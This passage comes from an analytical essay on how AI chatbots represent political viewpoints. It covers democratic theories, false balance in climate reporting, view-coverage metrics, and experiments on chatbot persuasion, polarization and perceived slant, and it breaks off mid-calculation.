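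Deliberative theorists admit views that people can defend with reasons others could accept. Rawls gave the best-known account of this in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Reasonable people, in his sense, propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest people will disagree, because evidence is complex and people's experiences differ. Theorists who use this standard may therefore admit a mistaken view and exclude a popular one.

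Agonists admit people who accept their opponents' right to take part, and they care less about the kind of reasons those people give. Suppose someone opposes votes at 16 because scripture places the young under their parents' authority. People of other faiths can't be expected to accept that premise, so Rawls would want this person to offer, in due course, a reason they could accept. An agonist would admit the argument as it stands.

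AI researchers sometimes combine these tests without saying so. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, count a view if it has either inconclusive evidence or significant public support behind it, so a false view counts if enough people believe it.

### Three hard cases

The tests disagree most about views that many developers would rather not think about. Here are three, with invented levels of support and a participatory cut-off of 5%:

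| View | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Agonistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans aren't warming the climate" (25% of adults) | Admit | Admit | Exclude | Admit, if its holders accept their opponents |
| "Members of one religion should lose the vote" (3%) | Admit where lawful | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| "Voting should be compulsory" (60% in country A, 2% in country B) | Admit in both | Admit in A only | Admit in both | Admit in both |

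The climate claim passes three of the tests, but none of the theories requires a model to present it as possibly true. A liberal would let the model write a speech defending the claim if a user asked for one, but would still want the default answer to be accurate, since people can't pursue their own purposes with false information. A participatory answer would report that a quarter of adults believe the claim and that they are mistaken.

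Pepermans and Maeseele (2017), in *Climate Change Journalism*, defend an agonistic approach to the news but accept climate science, which agonists might seem the most likely to treat as open. In their view, people who deny climate change attack the least political part of the subject, and the resulting argument about science distracts everyone from the real conflict over how to organise society.

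The proposal to take the vote from a religious group shows how weak the participatory test is by itself. The test excludes the proposal for having too few supporters, and would admit it if support rose to 10%. A participatory theorist could appeal to political equality instead, but then the percentage would no longer matter. Rawls's test gives a better reason to exclude the proposal, because some citizens could not be expected to accept its terms as equals. A developer who leaves it off the list of options may still need to mention it, since people in the targeted group have an interest in knowing that it has supporters.

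Compulsory voting raises the question of whose opinions to count. If country A has 10 million adults and country B has 90 million, support across both is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 90}{100} = 7.8\%$$

The view would pass a 5% cut-off for the two countries together, although it falls below 5% in B, where most of the people live. For most questions about law, the sensible population to use is that of the country making the decision, wherever the user is. Someone in B who asks about A's election law needs to hear the debate in A. This rule doesn't settle which population to use for climate policy or war, where one country's decision affects people in many others.

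A deliberative theorist would add that the arguments for compulsory voting are no weaker in B than elsewhere. If hardly anyone in B has considered them, that is a reason to include them.

### What newspapers got wrong about climate change

Even a good list of views can mislead people if the question is factual and settled, because giving well-supported and poorly supported claims similar weight creates false balance.

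The classic study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 stories about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that dealt with its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, which matched the science best. About 6% emphasised doubts, and 6% presented only the human contribution.

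Boykoff and Boykoff blame reporters' habit of quoting both sides, which lets them look objective when they lack the time or expertise to check a claim. A developer who trains a model to present both sides whenever people disagree would build the same habit into it.

But the researchers also counted it as bias when stories about what to do balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, as 78% of 367 stories did. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, objects that they confused what science had found with what people should do about it. It quotes a later article in which Maxwell Boykoff himself wrote that the human contribution was a matter of clear scientific consensus, while calling climate change a "serious threat" was a judgment call. The objection seems right. The 53% is still evidence of false balance, but the 78% mostly isn't, because scientists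 can estimate how much a voluntary scheme would cut emissions, but their findings can't settle how much cost people should bear.

Newspapers have since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% were accurate, 6% were falsely balanced, and 4% denied or played down the human role. The comparison with the 2004 study is rough, because the newer sample covers more countries and includes letters and editorials. Some conservative newspapers, such as Britain's *Daily Mail*, were significantly less accurate than the rest. McAllister and colleagues note that researchers often still cited the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem.

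In *Beyond false balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) studied 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 and found that only 2–4% challenged any given part of the scientific consensus. Yet people who reject the consensus appeared in almost a fifth of the articles. More than 69% of those articles presented them negatively, often by quoting them and then dismissing what they said. Most of the 11 articles that presented them favourably didn't quote them. Counting quotations would therefore have credited deniers with a voice in hostile articles while missing most of the favourable coverage, and an audit of AI answers that relied on quotations could make the same errors.

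Dividing an answer's text among views by share is also the wrong target for a settled fact. On the climate claim in the table, the equal target would give deniers half the answer and the reflective target a quarter. Even a target based on expert opinion would give them about 3%, since McAllister and colleagues cite research in which 97% of relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. The reader needs to know how strong the evidence is, and none of these shares measures that.

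Researchers at Northwestern University (2022) found that false balance can make people doubt a scientific consensus. A chatbot might be especially prone to false balance when a user expresses doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models and 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and did not find that the models shifted toward false balance. When users doubted climate science, Llama 3.1 used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. On vaccines, though, its rebuttals of myths became weaker.

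A single sceptical message had little effect on Mistral 7B, apparently because the model's internal activity barely reflected the doubt. A classifier reading that activity could tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones only 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two models. These models are small and old, but the result shows why a developer should test each subject separately.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports a less reassuring result from a study that deliberately used prompts likely to push chatbots towards misinformation. The researchers checked the answers for false balance between science and non-science, among other faults.

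### Firm on the facts, plural on the values

Many political questions contain both facts and values. Suppose someone asks, "Should we admit fewer immigrants to protect wages?" A model can divide the question into parts and treat each one differently:

| Part of the question | Kind of disagreement | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration lower average wages? | Mostly settled for rich countries | State the finding: little effect in the long run |
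| Does it lower the pay of the least educated workers? | Disputed among economists | Give the range of estimates and explain why they differ |
| Whose gains and losses matter most? | Values | Present the competing views |
| Should the country admit fewer people? | Facts and values together | Show how each view leads to a policy |

A short answer could read: "Immigration has had little long-run effect on average wages in most rich countries. Economists disagree about how much it lowers pay for the least educated workers. Some people would restrict immigration to protect those workers, even if the risk is small. Others give more weight to the migrants, whose pay usually rises a lot, or to employers and consumers. Some want less immigration for reasons unrelated to wages."

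The first two sentences stay the same under any theory of democracy, but the rest can change. A participatory answer would add how many people hold each view, and a deliberative one would add objections. An auditor should therefore calculate shares only for the part of the answer about values. Otherwise, the score will penalise the model for stating a fact without an opposing view.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, defines neutrality for its AI judges with eight rules. Among other things, an article should present significant viewpoints proportionally, avoid exaggerating fringe views, and avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts. Anyone applying these rules must first decide which claims are seriously contested.

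Test sets often mix factual questions with disputes over values. *MillStone* (2025) lists questions from an earlier dataset, ConflictingQA, including whether water has been found on the Moon and whether affirmative action is reverse discrimination. A good answer about the Moon should be short and firm, so a test that rewarded many perspectives on every question would encourage a worse answer.

Some factual questions need a plural answer. Which country a disputed territory belongs to, for example, depends on whose authority one recognises. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims collected from the database Wikidata. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes, so a model can be too firm about facts as well as too balanced. Letting the models reason first did more harm than good.

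Pepermans and Maeseele would object to the table, because they think factual claims are bound up with ideas about what kind of world is desirable. They have a point about which facts get selected. An answer that reports the wages of existing residents but not those of migrants reflects a judgment about whose pay matters, even if every number is correct. That is a reason to report both, but it doesn't make either number a matter of opinion. Facts and value judgments are easily mixed. Pepermans and Maeseele's own summary of climate science includes the claim that the harms of climate change outweigh the benefits, which requires a judgment about how to weigh them.

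People will also disagree about which questions are open, as *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) points out. It adds that developers in different regions may want their models to take a stand where others want neutrality. It also found that models stayed very neutral when writing answers but took sides when judging them, so a developer who asks a model to sort open questions from settled ones should not assume the sorting will be neutral.

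### Where the list comes from

Once a developer knows which part of a question is open, the list of views on it has to come from somewhere. Each method has its own gaps:

| Method | How a view gets on the list | What the list tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Researchers offer it as an option | Views nobody thought to offer |
| Clustered votes | Participants write statements and vote on them | Views that no participant wrote down |
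| Crowd discussion | Someone posts it online | People who don't use the site |
| Experts | Specialists name it | Everyday experience and unfashionable opinions |
| Language model | A model generates it | Rare views; it may also add views nobody holds |

A large, representative sample can't make up for a bad list of options, even if a survey looks like the most democratic method. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about feedback on models, where people can't choose a view they were never shown. They advise checking the sampling, question wording, date and weights before using national figures. In the clustered voting behind OvertonBench, participants could supply the statements, but 60 people per question will still miss many views.

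Online discussions contain views in people's own words. But a peer reviewer of the Reddit-based test by Mundada and colleagues noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The reviewer also noted that the test mostly records whether a view is present, not how common it is, so a view found in a few comments could count as much as a very popular one. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

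*PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines the language of Reddit with the structure of Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim. This suits deliberative theory because each view comes with reasons, but it probably underrepresents people who don't argue that way. Models tested on it overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. Such a model might mistake "16-year-olds pay tax, but they should still wait until 18 to vote" for support for votes at 16. A developer who used a model to list the views could therefore include some that nobody holds.

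Experts can help with countries whose debates the developer doesn't know. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* used experts to assess eight chatbots across 15 countries, and notes that many earlier evaluations covered only one country. But experts in a country often went to the same universities and read the same newspapers, so their lists of views may agree only because of that shared background.

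*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses, without a predefined list of views. This avoids arguments about what counts as a separate view, but a person reading "keep 18" in an answer wants to know which other positions exist, and somebody has to name those positions.

The best approach is probably to collect candidate views from several of these sources and then ask a sample of the relevant population whether they hold them. For a question about the voting age, that sample should include 16-year-olds.

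### Coverage needs validity

Auditors can check an answer against such a list with the coverage and validity measures that Wu and Bodhwani proposed in October 2026:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

$O_H$ is the reference list of views that people support, $O_M$ is the set of views in the model's answer, and each numerator is the number of views in both.

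Coverage alone rewards guessing. Suppose an answer contains $m$ views, of which $k$ are on the list, and the model adds another that has a probability $p$ of matching a view it hasn't covered yet. Expected coverage rises by $p/|O_H|$ and can never fall, so even a wild guess is worth making. Expected validity becomes

$$\frac{k+p}{m+1}$$

which is lower than $k/m$ whenever $p$ is less than $k/m$. A guess therefore lowers expected validity unless it is at least as likely to be right as the views already in the answer. These are the scores for three answers about the voting age:

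| Views in the answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep 18" and "16 for all elections" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All four positions in the poll | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three positions in the poll and nine invented ones | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On coverage alone, the answer with nine invented positions scores higher than the two-sided one, but its readers would believe in nine political camps that don't exist. Wu and Bodhwani also want auditors to remove duplicates, so that a model can't raise its score by stating one position in several ways.

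A validity score is only as reliable as the list of opinions used to calculate it. If some 16-year-olds want to vote only after passing a civics course, and the pollster never asked them, an answer that mentions their view scores lower even though the opinion is real. Agonists should worry about this, because a developer who trains a model for high validity will make it less likely to mention the views of people the list left out. When an answer scores low, someone should look for supporters of the unmatched views before treating those views as invented.

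Wu and Bodhwani define validity by what people support or regard as defensible, not by what is true, so "humans aren't warming the climate" would count as valid if a survey put it on the list. An answer could score 1.00 on both measures and still contain a popular falsehood, so its facts need a separate check.

The scores also depend on the country. In Austria, where 16-year-olds can already vote, a made-up list might be keeping the age at 16, raising it to 18 and lowering it to 14. An answer with the four positions from the original poll would match two of these three, giving it a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 0.50. Wu and Bodhwani suggest using a separate list for each group, but found little research that does so. Of the 29 works they classified by goal and population, only four studied whether answers cover a range of views, and none did so for particular countries or subgroups.

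### The views models will express

Training also sets limits on which views a model will express. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) mapped these limits for 27 models from eight providers. They gave the models extreme political personas, such as an authoritarian on the economic right, and asked for short essays on 62 political statements. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. The researchers used these ratings to place each persona on a map with an economic and a social axis, then measured how much of the map each model could reach.

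The models covered between 0.3% of the map (Claude 2.1) and 67.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), and eight of the 27 covered more than half. Newer models generally covered more than older ones, though their default positions were also further to the left and more socially liberal. GPT-5-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the test, covered 62.5%. Even the newest models in the study are now old. Bućan and colleagues tested more recent models, which moved close to both economic extremes, but only by rating statements.

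A small area on the map can mean that a model refuses to argue for a view or that it argues for it badly, and the map doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how good the arguments are. A liberal would want both the refusals and the bad arguments fixed. A deliberative theorist would mind less if a model refused to argue for taking away a group's rights, as long as it could explain that some people want this.

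Most models did poorly on left- and right-authoritarian views and on views that combined free markets with social liberalism. Some authoritarian positions fail the deliberative and agonistic tests. But someone who wants low taxes and few restrictions on private life can accept other citizens as equals and opponents as legitimate, so none of the four theories gives a developer a reason to leave that view out.

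Models' answers also favor one side when the user hasn't asked for one. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models on writing tasks about 212 issues, nearly all of which lack a consensus in society. Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini tended to be neutral or ambivalent on the politically contested ones, which is reassuring for the most familiar disputes, but a user who asks about a less familiar one may get a single view with no sign that others exist.

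## Do balanced or challenging answers affect people as the theories assume

A reader who gets a single view on an unfamiliar issue may adopt it, argue with it or forget it within a week. The four theories of democracy make different assumptions about what readers do with an answer, and researchers have tested parts of each assumption.

| Theory | What it assumes about people | What would count against it |
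|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Users can steer a chatbot towards what they need | They absorb its slant without meaning to |
| Participatory | Seeing where society stands moves people to take part | Informed readers do no more than anyone else |
| Deliberative | Hearing opposing reasons improves people's judgement | They dig in, or change their minds for bad reasons |
| Agonistic | Opponents can clash with passion and not become enemies | Heated disagreement makes them more hostile |

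### Can users steer a chatbot?

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) casts some doubt on the liberal theory's assumption. The researchers had 299 American Democrats and Republicans each talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly prompted to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants learned about obscure topics and then gave their opinion. In another, they played a mayor dividing spare money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after talking to the chatbot.

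People moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it opposed their own party's views. Democrats who talked to the conservative version took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0% more and public safety 6.6% less. Participants who noticed the slant moved just as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew a lot about AI moved slightly less, but this is only a correlation.

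The participants did try to steer the chatbot. In the opinion task, about 81% opened with a question like "What is covenant marriage?", and many went on to ask for pros and cons. Only about 6% asked what the model thought. These are sensible questions, but a slanted chatbot can answer the opening one with selective facts. A liberal can fairly reply that the researchers hid the slant and gave people no way to change it, which is what liberals object to. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against hidden defaults than against user control. It also suggests that a warning label wouldn't be enough, since noticing the slant didn't help.

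News readers also have trouble seeing how software filters their news. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues gave 151 Swiss people a news app for five weeks. The app showed 28 people a politically diverse mix of articles, 35 people articles that matched their own politics, and the other 88 the newest articles. Afterwards, the three groups rated the news as about equally broad and impartial.

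The liberal assumption seems much more likely to hold for everyday tasks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that seeking information, writing and handling documents make up 89.5% of what users do in political conversations with AI. Someone who needs help with a letter to a government office knows what she wants and can usually tell whether she got it, unlike someone who asks an open question about covenant marriage. None of these studies tested whether people given visible political settings end up better informed by their own standards, so the central liberal proposal remains untested.

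### Does information make people take part?

In *Democratic consequences of incidental exposure to political information*, Nanz and Matthes combined 106 samples with more than 100,000 respondents and found that people who come across political information by chance tend to know more about politics, discuss it more and participate more. These links are substantially weaker in studies that follow the same people over time, and part of the pattern probably arises because active people come across more political information. The remaining link modestly supports mentioning the voting-age bill to somebody who asked about schools.

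The Swiss experiment is a more direct test, because Heitz and colleagues modelled their diverse mix on Helberger's participatory recommender. The mix contained at least one article for each political orientation, with slightly more from the centre. People who saw it reported voting, signing petitions and talking about politics no more often than people who saw the newest articles, and they rated their political knowledge no higher. With only 28 readers in the diverse group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

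*When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with a news app during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. The app showed 65 users the news as published and gave priority to news about small parties for another 78. The second group read more about several small parties and knew more about some of them, but its party preferences were no different from the first group's. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023), another account of the experiment, adds that reading a lot about a party could change readers' attitudes towards its issues. Critics of equal or inverse representation fear that giving unpopular views more room increases support for them. In this experiment it mostly increased knowledge, which suggests that a developer could give abolition of the voting age a proper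 paragraph without winning supporters for it.

Balanced information might even discourage participation. *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) used two national surveys of Americans, from the 1992 and 1996 elections. In the 1996 survey, 780 people described more than 1,700 people they talked politics with. Those whose contacts disagreed with them more were less likely to vote, took part in fewer campaign activities and made up their minds later. This held after Mutz accounted for political interest and strength of partisanship. The finding sets deliberative aims against participatory ones, because the people who hear the other side most would then be the least likely to take part.

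Mutz proposed two explanations for why people with politically mixed friends participate less in politics. One is ambivalence, since people who see merit on both sides feel less urge to act. The other is that taking a side in front of friends who disagree puts the friendship at risk. Ambivalence accounted for only a small part of the effect, which was sizable among people who dislike face-to-face conflict. A chatbot can make its users ambivalent, but they don't risk a friendship by disagreeing with it. If Mutz's explanations are right, a balanced answer should discourage political participation less than a politically mixed group of friends does.

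Later research casts doubt on whether exposure to opposing views reduces participation. *Ambivalent social networks and their consequences for participation* used a panel of 1,555 Americans from the 2000 election and found that conflicting pressures hardly reduced participation and helped people form considered preferences. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The correlation between exposure to opposing views and participation was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05. Even at the ends of that interval, exposure would explain less than 0.3% of the differences in participation. The result did not vary with the topic, the source of the opposing views or the research method.

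So deliberative and participatory aims conflict less than Mutz's surveys suggested. But a correlation of zero doesn't support the hope that balanced information would increase participation. When opposing views do mobilise people, they may not produce the kind of participation that participatory theorists want. Lu and Gall Myrick's *Cross-Cutting Exposure on Facebook and Political Participation* (2016), an experiment with 193 people, found that opposing news motivated low-effort participation more effectively than high-effort participation, and did so through anger and anxiety.

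The participatory answer described earlier also includes who decides, when, and how to contact them. None of these studies tested the effect of including that information, although it is the part of the answer most likely to change what people do.

### Do people judge better, or just differently?

Deliberative theorists want people to revise opinions that can't survive a good objection. Most experiments with chatbots measure whether opinions change, which is easier to count. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a study of 83 people who discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed:

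| Chatbot | People | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. It also changed more minds than the reinforcing one, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, which is unsurprising in groups this small. A deliberative theorist would want objections to have some effect, but we can't tell from the figures whether people had found a flaw in their reasoning or had grown tired of arguing.

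*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of judgement because it also includes fact-checking. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people, and measured agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. Models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a control group, while models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

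So far this fits deliberative theory, because people responded to reasons more than to psychological technique. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence but couldn't judge its quality. Knowing more about the user added less than half a point, so tailoring an answer to the user seems less dangerous than filling it with dubious facts.

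These models were arguing for one side. A balanced answer would presumably move people less, but it would still move some of them. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) cites a study in which a nonpartisan AI voter guide affected voting intentions. A deliberative theorist expects information to change minds and wouldn't consider this influence a failure, but it means that a developer can't stay out of politics by being neutral.

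A chatbot's reputation for fairness may matter as much to persuasion as its arguments do. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot debated people for three rounds to correct a misconception about economics. It was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, found that noticing a slant did not protect people from being swayed by it. The newer study is probably the better guide, because it experimentally varied whether people saw the chatbot as biased, while Fisher and colleagues only asked people afterwards what they had noticed. If so, a chatbot that seems partisan on the voting age will also be less effective at correcting a user who is wrong about immigration and wages.

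The evidence that people learn from the other side is stronger. Broockman and Kalla, in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, ran a field experiment with Fox News viewers and found that sustained exposure to opposing news changed both what they knew and what they thought, at least on the issues the other outlet covered. A single chatbot answer provides far less exposure. Learning also seems to depend on the reader's own effort, so a well-written objection is of little use to someone who skims it. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analyses 397 political conversations with a chatbot and concludes that engagement, and people's confidence in their own political abilities, matter more for learning than the explanations do.

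The best-known experiments on AI and group deliberation tested the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler and co-workers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the one they liked best, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

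That is good evidence that a model can help people find common ground. It is weaker evidence for the deliberative assumption, because people can converge on a poorly reasoned statement, and Tessler and colleagues didn't measure meta-consensus. The participants also wrote down their own views first and criticised a draft, which the reader of a single answer doesn't do. An agonist would add that less division after a discussion isn't obviously an improvement.

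The evidence indicates that people respond to reasons but do not reliably pick out the sound ones. None of these studies tested whether readers could defend their conclusions better after an answer that gives reasons and objections than after one that gives only reasons.

### Can opponents clash without becoming enemies?

The result that worries people most about challenging answers comes from a Twitter experiment. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) offered Americans $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The estimate rises to 0.60 for Republicans who could answer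 every question about the posts, but only 53 people could.

Later field experiments have mostly not found this kind of backfire. Broockman and Kalla's viewers became more moderate. Levy (2020) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets and found that opposing news made people less negative about the other party, but found no sign that it changed their political opinions. Bail and colleagues point out that the political elites whose messages they used are more polarised than ordinary voters, which may be one reason for the difference. In an agonistic answer, quoting a party leader on votes at 16 may therefore annoy that party's opponents more than quoting a parent or a teacher would.

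The Swiss news experiment looks encouraging until one works through its numbers. Heitz and colleagues report that diverse news went with more tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. Their estimated effect, on a five-point scale, is

$$1.443 - 2.567\,p$$

where $p$ runs from 0 for the most conservative users to 1 for the most liberal. That gives a gain of 1.44 points at the conservative end, 0.16 in the middle and a loss of 1.12 at the liberal end. The result is therefore a gain for conservatives and perhaps a loss for liberals, not a general rise in tolerance. It also rests on one survey item and 28 readers, and because the researchers asked about tolerance only at the end, the groups may have differed from the start.

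Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested disagreement with chatbots directly. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers then measured the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. It had averaged 47.5 points beforehand. These are the changes relative to talking with an agreeable member of one's own party:

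| Chatbot's party and view | Change in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | Cooler towards their own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer towards the other party |

The last row is the agonist's case, in which the opponent keeps disagreeing. The effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. They had also told the chatbot to stay civil, which may account for some of the warmth. So the experiment doesn't show that open disagreement brings opponents closer, though it gives no sign that civil disagreement makes them enemies. The biggest improvement came from an opponent who agreed, which fits poorly with agonists' distrust of consensus.

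People found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, although these were at least as good on objective measures of deliberation. Participants' positions on the issue didn't shift in any condition. Hostility can evidently fall while disagreement remains, which fits Mouffe's hope of turning enemies into adversaries. However, some of the reduction came from people caring less about their own side, which she would welcome less.

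That experiment did not include passionate argument, but *It ain't easy* (2025) varied both emotional language and the presence of minority voices in news shown to 715 people. Both had at best very small effects on policy support, tolerance and participation. These results don't support critics who expect charged language to breed enmity or theorists who expect it to rouse people, though a single session may be too short for either effect. Extreme versions may also have left readers less satisfied. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, quote the study's conclusion that audiences have a "limited appetite" for them. The agonistic assumption has survived so far mainly because nobody has tested it properly. A proper test would present both camps' views at full strength and measure whether readers still accept their opponents' right to take part.

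### What is left after a month

Most of the chatbot results were measured right after a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month later. Effects on feelings about parties faded faster. When Kim and colleagues followed up at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference between the groups was that people who had encountered disagreement from their own side still saw their party as further from their own view. This suggests that answers naming opposing camps could be slightly improved by mentioning people who disagree with their own camp, such as a supporter of votes at 16 in a party that mostly opposes the policy.

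Preferences between candidates move less than opinions on issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* covers experiments, run around recent American, Canadian and Polish elections, in which a model argued for one side over three to five rounds. The effects were larger than those of typical political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In the American presidential experiment, with over 2,000 adults, the shift was only a couple of points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

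A rough calculation puts this in proportion. Suppose one voter in ten has such a conversation, it moves them by 2 points, and a third of that lasts until election day. The average across all voters is then

$$0.1 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.07 \text{ points}$$

which would matter only in an extremely close race. People who consult a chatbot every week might move much further, or they might stop reacting. None of these experiments lasted long enough to tell.

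### When everyone asks the same few models

The effect on one reader can be small while the effect on public debate is large, because a few models answer millions of people. If readers spread themselves over many sources with unrelated slants, most of the slants cancel. If the sources lean the same way, they don't. For $k$ equally popular sources whose slants typically push readers by $s$ points, with a correlation of $r$ between any two, the typical net push on the public is

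$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

If a typical slant is 2 points, a hundred newspapers with unrelated slants would produce a net push of about 0.2 points, while five chatbots whose slants have a correlation of 0.7 would produce about 1.7. These inputs are invented, but Bućan and colleagues found that commercial models share a progressive lean on social questions, so a high correlation is plausible. Adding more chatbots at that correlation would barely reduce the push, which would stay above 1.6 points even with an unlimited number of them.

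*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls one version of this danger "manufactured consensus", in which political bias and excessive agreeableness shift people's views without their noticing. It suggests that offering users chatbots with different personas might help, but says that researchers have hardly studied this. According to the formula, such personas would need different slants, not just different names and manners. A sycophantic model, which agrees with everyone, pushes people apart instead of in one direction. The public can then become more divided while the average opinion stays the same, so a study that reports only averages would miss the change.

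People also encounter arguments outside chatbots. In *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, Mutz (2025) finds that Americans have kept talking politics with people who disagree with them. Such conversations could correct a shared slant, provided the participants haven't all asked the same model first.

Besides a slant, a public could also come to share the same few arguments. If every student in the country gets the same three arguments for votes at 16, school debates will become more alike even if each answer is fair, and an argument that no model mentions may drop out of the discussion. The experiments described here can't detect this because they assign answers to individuals and then question each person separately. To detect it, researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to different kinds of answers and later record which arguments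 people there use with each other.

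## Who chooses the theory now, and who should

If whole countries come to share the arguments of a few chatbots, it matters who decides what those chatbots include. At present, it is mostly the companies that build them. These companies rarely mention theories of democracy and instead talk about neutrality, objectivity or even-handedness. But training a neutral model requires a test of neutrality, and every such test favours some theories of democracy over others.

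### Asking the public which answers lean

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people the answers in pairs without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

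The questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, so the researchers doubt that people mistook accurate facts for slant. But the models are old, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. A company can therefore attract customers by seeming neutral, even if its answers don't become more informative.

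This test comes closest to participatory theory, because ordinary people set the standard. But its scale has only two ends, so a participant can report that an answer about the voting age favours one party, but not that it left out people who would abolish the age limit. The standard also changes with public opinion, so an answer that seemed partisan in Scotland before 16-year-olds got the vote could have seemed neutral a few years later.

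### Does covering more views make an answer seem biased?

A test of perceived slant could even reward a model for leaving views out. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the slant study shares with OvertonBench, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (correlation −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that including minority views can make an answer seem biased, so a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits them.

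The explanation is plausible, but the data hardly support it. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(-0.41) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{7-3}}\right)$$

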